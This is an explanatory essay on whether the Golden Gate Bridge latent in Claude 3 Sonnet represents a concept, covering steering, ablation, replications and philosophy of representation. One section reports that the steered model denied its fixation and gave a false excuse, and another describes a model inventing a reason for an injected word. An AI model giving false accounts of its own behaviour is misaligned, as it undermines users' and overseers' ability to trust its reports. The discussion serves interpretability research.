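Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also replied to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, using Anthropic's clamping procedure, again on Gemma 2 9B. They labeled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. For each latent, they looked for a tag that its activity predicted well, considering both false alarms and misses, and then tuned the clamping strength. Their latents performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Labels based only on activity also predicted the effects of steering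 surprisingly well. This supports the inference that Templeton and colleagues made for the bridge, from the inputs that activate a latent to the effects of turning it up.

AxBench measures how well a method controls a model, not whether the method has found the model's representation of a concept. Prompting scores highest, but the instruction "always mention baseball" is not how a model represents baseball. A direction that the model does use for a concept might also score badly because steering with it makes the text less fluent. These scores are good reason to doubt that latents are the best tool for steering, but they don't rule out any of the three readings of the bridge latent.

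### Latents that respond and latents that steer

Arad and colleagues based their filter on the distinction between input latents, which mainly track what is in the text, and output latents, which mainly affect what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they applied the model's final step directly to each latent's decoder direction. This step normally turns an activation into a score for every token. They kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

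A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list of 20. Its output score measures how likely the model is to continue the neutral opening "In my experience," with the highest-ranked token on that list when the model is pushed hard along the latent's direction.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for variants of the word "primary" and an output score close to zero. At moderate strength, it had no useful effect on sentences beginning "She saw a". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". At the right strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

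Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma models and found that few had high values on both scores. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both tended to be low in the middle. The bridge latent comes from the middle of Sonnet, so a typical latent from its layer might have little direct effect on the next word. The bridge latent clearly affects Sonnet's answers, which could mean that it is unusual or that the output score misses latents whose influence depends on processing in later layers.

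The "primary" latent suggests how such an influence could work. Turning it up made the model continue as though it had just read the word "primary", rather than making it write the word. The tenfold clamp may similarly have made every token of the question resemble a mention of the bridge. Sonnet would then have answered as if the question were about the bridge.

Correctly predicting a latent's steering effects from the texts that activate it is stronger evidence for the interpretation if such predictions often fail. Templeton and colleagues noted that a mismatch between activation and steering could mislead them, but reported no sign of one. Later papers cite an October 2024 Anthropic study of steering in the same model, by Durmus and colleagues, as evidence that activating texts don't always predict effects on behaviour. The correct prediction for the bridge latent therefore doesn't replace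 testing other latents, or testing the bridge latent's effects on unrelated subjects.

### The missing ablation

Clamping shows that the direction can cause Sonnet to talk about the bridge, but not whether Sonnet uses the direction when it reads or writes about the bridge without intervention. Ablation, which is clamping with $c = 0$, would test that. The new activation is then $\mathbf{x} - f\mathbf{u}$, which removes exactly what the latent contributed. The latent's activation $f$ is at most its natural maximum, a tenth of the value the team clamped it to.

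Templeton and colleagues do not report ablating the bridge latent or clamping it to a negative value. They did clamp the code-error latent to minus five times its maximum, and Sonnet then ignored a bug in a program and predicted the output that the corrected program would have given. Clamping the bridge latent to a negative value would still be weaker evidence than ablating it, because the encoder cannot produce negative activations.

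In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled ablation near the middle of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of autoencoder. One of their tasks assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words, then hides one pair among other words. The model has to find the pair and give its label. For each type of autoencoder, they selected latents that were active on nearly all examples of the task and set them to zero together, while keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they removed an equal number of other latents with similar activity, 20 times.

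With a TopK autoencoder, removing nine latents reduced accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, while the controls left it at 93.6% on average. With a plain ReLU autoencoder, the type Anthropic used for Sonnet, removing 25 latents reduced accuracy only to 76.5%, against 93.4% for the controls. Without the controls, one couldn't tell how much of either drop came from removing the right latents rather than from disturbing the model. For the bridge latent, suitable controls would be other latents about as active on the same texts, such as the one for names of landmarks.

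The smaller drop with the ReLU autoencoder is also a reason not to expect too much from ablating a single latent. In another task, Hoang and colleagues looked for latents that could make Gemma place a city in a different country, such as Paris in Japan, without changing other facts about the city. They used an existing method that searches for the smallest sufficient set of latents, and it selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 in the ReLU dictionary. That set covers many cities, so no single city needs all of it. But if Sonnet's facts about landmarks are similarly spread across many latents, ablating one might have little effect even if Sonnet normally uses it, as the shared reading predicts.

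Being able to change a model's output through a dictionary also doesn't establish that training the dictionary has found the units the model works with. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their autoencoders at random starting values. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones in tests of causal editing.

An ablation would be most informative if we repeated it in many contexts and recorded which words became less likely each time. Hoang and colleagues did this for individual latents in Gemma. Ablating a latent always changes the activation along the same line, but later layers process that change together with the rest of the text, so its effect on the output can differ between contexts. Few latents had the same effect in every context. Latents associated with stable facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects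 that varied in an orderly way, usually along several directions, while those associated with operations like copying a word mostly had effects with no simple pattern.

The bridge latent's effect could change with the question and still be consistent with the latent representing the concept of the bridge. If ablating the latent always made "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" less likely, whatever the question, its role would seem to be producing the name. If ablation made "Francisco" less likely after a question about the city, "1937" after one about the opening and "Strauss" after one about the engineer, later layers would have to be using the latent to retrieve different facts about the bridge.

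## The public demonstration and attempts to repeat it

On Thursday 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic released a version of Sonnet on its chat site with the bridge latent turned up. The model was online for 24 hours, according to a note Anthropic later added to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). Willison (2024) wrote about the model at 8:17 on Friday morning, while it was still running, and later added that it seemed to be gone.

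The demonstration produced many more answers than the one in the paper. But users chose the questions and probably shared the oddest replies, so we can't tell from the shared replies how often the model behaved in a given way.

### What the model wrote

In Anthropic's examples, the model recommended spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say the Golden Gate Bridge.

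Willison asked the model for pet pelican names and reported the results in a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it suited the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". The model's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels ended with chocolate poured over a bridge that pedestrians could still walk along.

Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper, described other replies in an interview on Roose and Newton's podcast episode *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* (2024). When asked for its favourite food, the model named cioppino, a San Francisco fish stew, to be eaten on the bridge. It also wrote a program that opened "goldengatebridge.txt" when asked for one that loads a file.

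Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the clamping strength. The paper's own experiment used ten times the maximum, but the public model may have used a different setting. Batson said only that the setting was high enough to keep the bridge coming up, but not so high that the model would just repeat the word "bridge". Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), includes one user who thought it was still too high. This user complained that the model misread questions as well as drifting towards the topic, and wished for a slider.

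### How surgical the change was

Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It stressed that it had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt or finetuned the model.

Clamping differs from both system prompting and finetuning. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation, so the model can read it and refer to it. Finetuning adjusts the model's weights using further training data, and it is hard to tell afterwards what each adjustment does. Clamping changes the activations along one known direction, without changing the text or the weights. Batson compared it to making a muscle twitch with an electric shock, as opposed to asking someone to move their arm.

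The effects were much less precise. Roose read out a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs that listed the bridge as an ingredient, "for incredible views", along with a mile of beach. In another answer, the model placed the Rwandan genocide in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937. An operation on Sonnet's representation of the bridge alone should change only its answers about the bridge.

The clamp acts on every token, whatever the topic, and also pushes the model's activations along overlapping directions, which may be why the model mentioned San Francisco and its fish stew as well as the bridge. Anthropic's intervention was therefore "surgical" in where it was applied, but its effects were broader.

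The answer about Rwanda mentions 1937, the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The sentence Roose quoted gives the year without naming the bridge, so later layers may have used the clamped direction to retrieve a fact about this particular bridge, not just to make its name more likely. But this is a single screenshot, and the model may already have named the bridge earlier in the answer.

Batson argued that the latent is where the bridge "sits" in the model, not "just something correlated with the Golden Gate Bridge". He reasoned that if you stimulate a nerve and the arm moves, you can be fairly confident that you have found the nerve that controls the arm. But a strong enough current spreads to neighbouring nerves, which could be what moves the arm. Stimulation alone also doesn't show whether the arm normally depends on this nerve. Testing that would require blocking the nerve, which corresponds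 to ablating the latent.

Some researchers thought the public was impressed by the wrong thing. In Mowshowitz's collection, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says that much of the excitement came from people who had never seen a model steered, and that the result differed from earlier ones only in degree. Replying to critics who called the method steering with extra steps, John Pressman argues that someone who builds a steering vector for the bridge has decided in advance that "the bridge" is the right category, whereas this direction appeared in the dictionary without anyone specifying it. On this view, the obsession matters less as evidence than the way Anthropic found the direction that caused it. Pressman's point favours the latent over a handmade vector, but a blend of topics can also appear in a dictionary without anyone specifying it.

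### Denials and apologies

A user called riceissa (2024) saved a long conversation with the model on 24 May as *golden gate claude, round 1*. When riceissa asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, the model denied being fixated. When asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and claimed that its first reply had "only described views of the iconic bridge". It said it had decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco.

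riceissa then proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. It agreed, soon mentioned San Francisco, and apologised once riceissa pointed this out. It lost the next rounds as well. At the end it wrote, "I clearly cannot resist mentioning the iconic Golden Gate Bridge."

Every apology follows a complaint from riceissa. By then both the mention of the bridge and the complaint were in the model's context, so it could apologise without any information about its own activations. An unmodified model given the same conversation would probably have apologised too. The denials may result from the method. A system prompt about the bridge would have given the model a true explanation to repeat, but nothing in this conversation explained the fixation, and the model gave a false one.

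In the answer about Rwanda, by contrast, the model called its own sentence obviously incorrect, apparently before the user had objected. Batson explained that the model constantly processes what it has written so far, and that the rest of the network, which was still working more or less normally, detected that something was wrong. Correcting a fact about Rwanda doesn't show that the model had detected what was causing the error.

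Do such replies come from a topic forced into the output, or had the clamp changed what Sonnet believed about itself? Mowshowitz wrote that the model "thinks it is the physical bridge", and Batson used similar words. If so, one would expect it to say so however people asked. Its answers depended a good deal on the question:

| Question | Answer | Relation to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| What is your physical form? (the paper) | It is the Golden Gate Bridge | Identical |
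| What do you imagine you look like? (Anthropic) | Probably like the Golden Gate Bridge | Looks like it |
| Who are you? (riceissa) | Claude, a computer program with no physical form | Fascinated by it |
| Where are you located? (riceissa) | On the Pacific coast, with the bridge rising to the west | Looking at it |

In its last reply to riceissa, the model wrote that it would never tire of "admiring her beauty", as if the bridge were something separate from itself. These answers fit the idea that the model was pushed toward the topic of the bridge better than the idea that its beliefs about itself changed. The bridge appears as the model's body when the question asks about a body, and as a view when the question asks about a place.

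The public model's answers are hard to compare with those in the paper. The public model may have run at a lower steering strength. Chat services also commonly put a standing instruction before each conversation, and if this one identified the model as Claude, it would have worked against the clamp. Even an unsteered model can describe itself differently when the prompt is reworded, so inconsistent answers don't rule out a change in the steered model's self-description.

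### Experiments on introspection

In October 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether its models can detect changes to their own activations. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that the Golden Gate experiment partly inspired the study. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) contrasts the 2024 model, which didn't seem aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly, with a model in the new experiments, which sometimes reported an unusual state before naming the concept behind it.

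*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the procedure:

1. Record the model's activations on a prompt that involves a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtract its activations on a control prompt.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector from step 1 while the model answers.
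4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and then identifies the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Models missed injections that were too weak and gave incoherent or invented answers when injections were too strong.

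The order of the words matters because of a requirement that the study calls internality. A model fails this requirement if it infers its state from its own output, as it might after writing a few sentences about the same landmark. riceissa's transcript is a good example of this.

A further requirement is that the model register something about its own state before it finishes describing that state. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate units that make it say "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer, and then produce "love" because the stimulation favours that word. The sentence would be accurate even if the model had not met the requirement. Sonnet's answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" could have come about in the same way.

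Another of these experiments may help to explain the false excuses in riceissa's conversation. The researchers put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally apologised and called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, the model said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Golden Gate Claude had the bridge direction in its activations at every token, and it explained its first mentions of the bridge as deliberate whimsy. But it could equally have invented that excuse from the text alone, and it apologised in the later rounds.

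The two cases differ too much to treat as a matched comparison. Nobody told Golden Gate Claude that its activations might have been altered, or systematically asked it to look for a change before it had mentioned the bridge. The 2025 study's vectors came from pairs of prompts instead of a dictionary. The study included Claude 3 Sonnet among its nine production models, but the two that performed best, Opus 4 and 4.1, were much newer.

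How widely the effect occurs is also uncertain. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result on a large open model, and its preferred explanation is something particular to Anthropic's training. It also cites positive evidence from an open Qwen model, but this is based on changes in word probabilities, which are harder to interpret because steering towards a concept can make its name more likely even if the model doesn't detect the steering.

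In July 2026 Anthropic used the bridge again, as an example of a concept that can be active without appearing in the output. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that the company told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. A model with the bridge "in mind" therefore doesn't always mention it, and the constant mentions in the 2024 demonstration may be due more to the strength of the clamp.

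### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025), who works at the AI company Hugging Face, tried to repeat the demonstration on a model that anyone can download. He knew of no earlier public reproduction. He used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and a published dictionary for layer 15. He found one latent there, number 21576, that clearly concerned the Eiffel Tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

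He first tried it on Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up latents in open models and steer with them. No single steering strength worked well for both of his test questions.

| Strength | Multiple of maximum | "Who are you?" | Ideas for starting a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | Claims to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
| 11 | 2.3 | Repetitive gibberish | Clear mention of the tower |

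Above 20, the output was almost always gibberish. Louapre found it unclear how Anthropic could clamp latents to five or ten times their maximum, which would be about 25 to 50 in this experiment.

Part of the explanation may be the unit of measurement. A typical activation in layer 15 of this model has a length of roughly 15, and the latent's maximum is about a third of that. Ten times the maximum would therefore add a vector more than three times as long as the activation. Louapre's best strength was 8.5, a little over half the typical length. With the invented figures used earlier for Sonnet, a maximum of 8 and a typical length of 64, ten times the maximum adds a vector only 1.25 times as long as the activation. If the bridge latent's real maximum is a small share of Sonnet's typical activation, "ten times" may be a much smaller change than it sounds.

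He then compared steering at this strength with a system prompt that told Llama to mention the tower in every answer. Another language model, GPT-OSS, scored the answers to 400 instructions on three criteria, each from 0 to 2. The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score, a harmonic mean as in AxBench, was 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for the prompt.

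The averages don't show how often steering failed. The lowest combined score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Louapre's own figure of about 20% probably refers to an improved version. A common failure was repetition, such as the letter "E" over and over.

Louapre got more mentions of the tower, without making the answers worse, by clamping the latent instead of adding a fixed amount to its current value. The two methods barely differ at ten times the maximum, but they can differ at this strength. If the latent is already at 4 because the model has just written "Eiffel", adding 8.5 takes it to 12.5, well into the range that produced gibberish, while clamping holds it at 8.5. Avoiding that range should mainly have made the answers more fluent, but the improvement was in mentions of the tower. Louapre suspects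 that other parts of the model counteract the steering and that clamping partly overcomes this. Louapre then made the answers more fluent by sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words.

Louapre also steered with eight Eiffel Tower latents at once, from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, but the gain over one latent was marginal. This may not count against the shared reading of the bridge latent, which concerns several latents in the same layer. The residual stream carries what is added at layer 11 on to layer 15 and beyond, so latents from different layers may largely repeat one another. Louapre also warns that his scores were noisy and that the search may have missed the best combination.

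AI Weirdness' *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower* describes an independent trial of the finished chatbot. Some answers were garbled, and others were normal and didn't mention the tower. When asked about its physical form, the model described a tower-like shape about 50 metres high. The real tower is more than six times as tall, so the steering made the model describe the tower but get one of its best-known facts wrong. The model also tended to bring up towers in general, elevators, views and climbing, so the steering affected much more than the one landmark, as it had with San Francisco and the cioppino.

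These results aren't direct evidence about Sonnet, which is a different model with a different dictionary. But other people can test the Llama version, because Llama's weights, the dictionary and Louapre's code are all public. Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* contains the files for the chatbot. For Golden Gate Claude, outsiders have only the published examples and saved conversations, and they can't rerun any of them.

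The Llama latent activates most strongly on "el", the last fragment of "Eiffel", before the model has read "Tower", so it might represent the name rather than the building. Anyone can check this by giving the model a passage about Gustave Eiffel's other work, or a description of the tower that never names it. One could also push equally hard along other latents' directions to see how much of the effect is specific to this one.

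Louapre's experiments only turn the latents up, so they don't include the ablation either. But a reader with a suitable computer could set latent 21576 to zero, ask Llama which city the Eiffel Tower is in and when it opened, and compare the answers with those to the same questions about Big Ben.

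## What it would take to represent a concept

Whether 34M/31164353 represents the Golden Gate Bridge depends partly on what "represents" means. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, and in that sense the latent is one automatically. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for an internal state that stands in for something and so helps to explain what a system does. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this stricter notion into three criteria that researchers can test on a language model:

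1. The activations carry information about a property of the input.
2. The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. An activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

### Carrying information

Harding measures information by how much knowing the activations $h$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Z$:

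$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, its average uncertainty in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. In the invented example from the discussion of weak activations, one token in a million refers to the bridge, and the latent is active on all of these and on one in 100,000 of the others. The uncertainty about whether a token refers to the bridge is about 21 millionths of a bit, and knowing whether the latent is active reduces it to about 5 millionths. The latent would therefore remove 77% of the uncertainty, even though only 9% of the tokens it is active on refer to the bridge.

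The information criterion is therefore easy to meet, and the latent meets it for many other properties, such as whether a text concerns San Francisco. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's route through the city depends on it.

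To find out whether activations carry information about a property, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The bridge latent's encoder resembles a probe, although nobody trained it specifically to detect the bridge. Harding distinguishes between using a probe to locate information and using it as a stand-in for how later layers read that information. The bridge latent locates information about the bridge well, but Sonnet's later layers may read that information along a different direction.

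### Using it

Harding's test for use is an idealised ablation, which reduces the information about one property and leaves the information about all other properties nearly unchanged. If the model uses the reduced information, its output should get worse in the expected way. In one of her examples, a model has to continue "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about singular and plural, the ablation should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses information about singular and plural.

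One could ablate the latent and ask Sonnet what year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. Its answers should then vary between 1937 and the opening years of other bridges, such as 1883 for the Brooklyn Bridge. If Sonnet wrote gibberish instead, the ablation would probably have damaged something else.

Setting the latent to zero only approximates this test and can mislead in both directions. Sonnet's answers might stay the same even though it normally uses the latent, because other parts of the activation still carry the information. Zeroing might also remove information about San Francisco, which would make answers about the city worse even if Sonnet had never used the latent to identify the bridge.

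Harding proposes using several probes for each property to guard against both errors. The ablation should lower the certainty of every probe for the bridge while hardly changing the predictions of the probes for San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing. Random changes of the same size show how much disturbance to expect from any change that large. Superposition makes perfect control impossible, though, because completely removing one direction also disturbs any that overlap with it.

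Harding also accepts that when two properties nearly always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "the most famous sight in San Francisco" could be such a pair. But researchers could use texts about the Bay Bridge to separate the Golden Gate Bridge from the invented blend of city, suspension bridges and sightseeing.

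Yetman asks for more than use in one task. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, should help with any journey in the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If Sonnet used the latent only to complete the name "Golden Gate Bridge", Harding could say that it represents the bridge relative to that task. To meet Yetman's conditions, the latent would also have to help Sonnet answer questions about the bridge's location, age and design, however they were worded. Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a latent that failed them might still be a representation of some kind.

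### Getting it wrong

A state misrepresents the bridge only if it normally carries information about the bridge but, on a particular input, leads later layers to treat the input as something it is not. Harding's example is BERT, a language model, wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that BERT has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb could change the activation so that it marks the word as a noun, leave everything else alone, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

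A comparable case for Sonnet would be a photograph of the red 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon that strongly activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Someone could ask Sonnet which city the picture shows, then set the latent to zero and ask again.

| Answer with the latent active | Answer with the latent at zero | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Lisbon | Sonnet misrepresents the scene, and the latent carries the error |
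| San Francisco | San Francisco | The error comes from another part of the activation |
| Lisbon | Lisbon | The latent has too narrow a label, or Sonnet ignores it here |
| Lisbon | A wrong city | The latent helps Sonnet to recognise this kind of bridge, so its label is too narrow |

In the top row, Sonnet itself makes a mistake. The two bottom rows describe a latent that people have labelled badly. If the latent really stood for red suspension bridges, its activity on the Lisbon photograph would be correct, and the wrong label wouldn't make Sonnet's answers worse.

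Even the result in the top row wouldn't distinguish a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge from the blend, because the blend includes San Francisco and could cause the same wrong answer. Asking when the bridge in the picture opened would be more informative. The Lisbon bridge opened in 1966 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937. If Sonnet answered 1937, and stopped doing so when the latent was set to zero, it would have misidentified the Lisbon bridge as the Golden Gate Bridge in particular.

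Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by forcing the latent on, and the model then brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. This looks like misrepresentation on a large scale, but the intervention caused the error. Harding warns that an intervention can push activations so far from their usual values that the model behaves strangely for that reason alone. The tenfold clamp is open to this objection, but a mistake the model made about a photograph without intervention would not be.

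Yetman objects to making misrepresentation a criterion. Yetman imagines a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will fail repeatedly. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is correct. The objection seems right about the definition, but the Lisbon test still helps distinguish Sonnet's errors from errors in the label.

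Another way to check a label is to produce a second one from different evidence. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" came from activating texts, which are evidence about the encoder. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates a description of a latent from its decoder direction. If its description of the bridge latent also mentioned the bridge, the label would fit both the encoder and the decoder. A description like "sightseeing in San Francisco" would be evidence for the blend.

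Natural language autoencoders, which date from May 2026, could provide a check that doesn't involve the dictionary. They use written descriptions in place of a sparse autoencoder's latents. One part of the system describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Researchers could compare these descriptions with the latent's activity. If the descriptions mentioned the bridge when the latent was strongly active and other subjects when it was weakly active, they would confirm both the label and its limits. They would still cover only the information in the activation, not how Sonnet uses it.

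### From a concept to a thought

The philosopher David Chalmers also uses the bridge latent as an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is about how to find out what an AI system believes and wants. He describes theories of mental content as relying mostly on two kinds of principle. Information principles explain a state's content by what causes the state, and use principles explain it by what the state causes. Neither kind seems sufficient alone. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave the content indeterminate.

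There is some evidence of both kinds for this latent. Mentions and pictures of the bridge activate it, and amplifying it makes Claude talk about the bridge. Chalmers says this behaviour leads researchers to hypothesise that the latent's direction corresponds to a concept of the bridge.

A latent can be well labelled without representing a concept. One latent in the same study is active when Sonnet flatters the user. A system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so this latent might track a habit of Sonnet's instead of something it represents. This doubt hardly applies to the bridge latent, because a bridge is not a habit that Sonnet could have.

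Evidence that a model uses a concept can also cover fewer cases than it seems to. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. An ablation of the bridge latent should therefore be tested with prompts that go from the bridge to San Francisco and prompts that go from San Francisco to the bridge.

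If the latent did turn out to be Sonnet's concept of the bridge, researchers could run the dictionary on every token and record which concepts were active, a method Chalmers calls concept logging. The log would contain no complete thoughts. For example, it could list the same four concepts for "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and the Brooklyn Bridge in 1883" and for the false sentence that swaps the years. In Chalmers's own, more serious example, a log that shows "kill" and "humans" doesn't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans".

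The missing part is binding, the way a model connects one concept to another. Chalmers points to a method by Feng and colleagues for detecting it directly. They trained one probe to recognise names, another to recognise countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together, the probes' outputs give a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. A similar method might connect the bridge latent with a latent for a year, but Chalmers thinks there is a long way to go.

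Representing a proposition is different from believing or desiring it. Sonnet could believe that the bridge is closed, suppose that it is closed in order to plan a detour, or have its closure as a goal. These attitudes would lead to different actions, and published work gives little reason to think that dictionaries capture them. So even if the latent is a concept, the output "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't show that the clamped Sonnet believed it was a bridge.

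### The strongest case for each reading

Templeton and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a model represents meaningful concepts as directions, so a direction that fits a concept is a natural candidate for its representation. They aimed to show that their labels are "good descriptions of what the features represent and how they function in the network". The best argument that the latent represents the concept of the bridge combines several results. The dictionary's training included no pictures and no measure of how Sonnet's output depends on each latent. Yet pictures of the bridge activate the latent, and steering with its decoder direction turns conversations towards the bridge. A bridge direction in Sonnet would explain all of these results, whereas an accident of training would have to produce the same subject each time.

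Robert_AIZI comes closest to defending the association reading, although he accepts that steering works. His *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the team named the latent after its strongest examples, displayed those examples and then clamped it to ten times its maximum. The input and output therefore match at two extremes, but the latent might do something else within its usual range. A defender of this reading can add that the blend could have produced nearly every reported result, from the six languages to the obsession with the bridge, so those results aren't evidence against it.

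The geometry of superposition supports the shared reading. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper that discusses the bridge latent, notes that directions in superposition are not at right angles, so activating one also activates others to a lesser extent. A later layer that reads the bridge direction will therefore also pick up some activity from its neighbours. A further argument is that Sonnet can name London boroughs that have no latent in the largest dictionary. It evidently represents them somehow, perhaps through a combination of latents, and it could represent the bridge that way too. A defender of the concept reading can reply that Sonnet may have a direction for each of these boroughs that the dictionary failed to learn.

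The latent carries information about the bridge on all three readings, but they differ on whether it meets the use criterion. On the association reading, Sonnet doesn't use the amount along this direction to tell which bridge a text is about. On the other two, it does, but they differ on how much Sonnet's identification of the bridge depends on this one direction.

Harding's distinction between a content and its vehicle, the physical pattern that carries it, clarifies that last disagreement. Her criteria apply to patterns of activations, typically whole vectors at some layer, so Sonnet's middle layer could represent the Golden Gate Bridge by all three criteria even if no single latent did. It is much easier to show that Sonnet has a concept of the bridge, which few people would doubt, than to show that this latent is the concept's vehicle.

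### The model's units or the dictionary's

If the bridge latent is a vehicle, it should belong to Sonnet and not just to the network that Anthropic trained to describe Sonnet. One reason to doubt that it does is that latents split in larger dictionaries. A model's neurons are the obvious alternative, because they are part of the computation whether or not anyone trains a dictionary.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues checked whether their latents just copied neurons. For a random subset of latents from the 1M dictionary, they correlated each latent's activity with that of every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team also compared a random set of latents with their best-matching neurons and saw almost no resemblance in content. The sample did not include the bridge latent, which belongs to a larger dictionary.

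Robert_AIZI objected that 0.3 is very high. He estimated that there were about 240,000 earlier neurons and simulated the search with random numbers. The best correlation stayed below 0.02. This is expected, because with 100,000 independent tokens a chance correlation is typically about 0.003 in size, and the largest of 240,000 would be about 0.015.

But a correlation far above chance can still be far from a match. Two invented cases give about 0.3:

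- A neuron is active on every famous landmark, and the latent is active on only one of them. If that landmark accounts for one in eleven of the neuron's activations, the correlation is about $\sqrt{1/11} \approx 0.30$.
- The latent's activity is the sum of equal, independent contributions from eleven neurons. Its correlation with each of them is again $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$.

In the landmark case, the dictionary contains a latent more specific than any neuron. In the eleven-neuron case, listing the neurons would completely explain the latent, and the dictionary would be a convenience. The 82% figure is consistent with both cases, but it does rule out that most of the sampled latents are near-copies of single neurons.

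A commenter replied to Robert_AIZI that some neurons respond to a single concept, so a dictionary should find those concepts too. The commenter took the low correlations as the strongest evidence that latents are a better basis for analysis than neurons, but wasn't sure anyone still disagreed.

By late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire disagreed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In a well-known example from 2020, an image model seemed to spread its representation of cars over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find this example, now says that nothing later in the model uses that combination of neurons. He also reports that after he changed the same model's architecture, but not its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret,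 compared with almost none before.

Cammarata studied neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of cases have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts. His "Titanic" neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. How well the bridge latent's label fits also depends on how many of its weak activations one counts.

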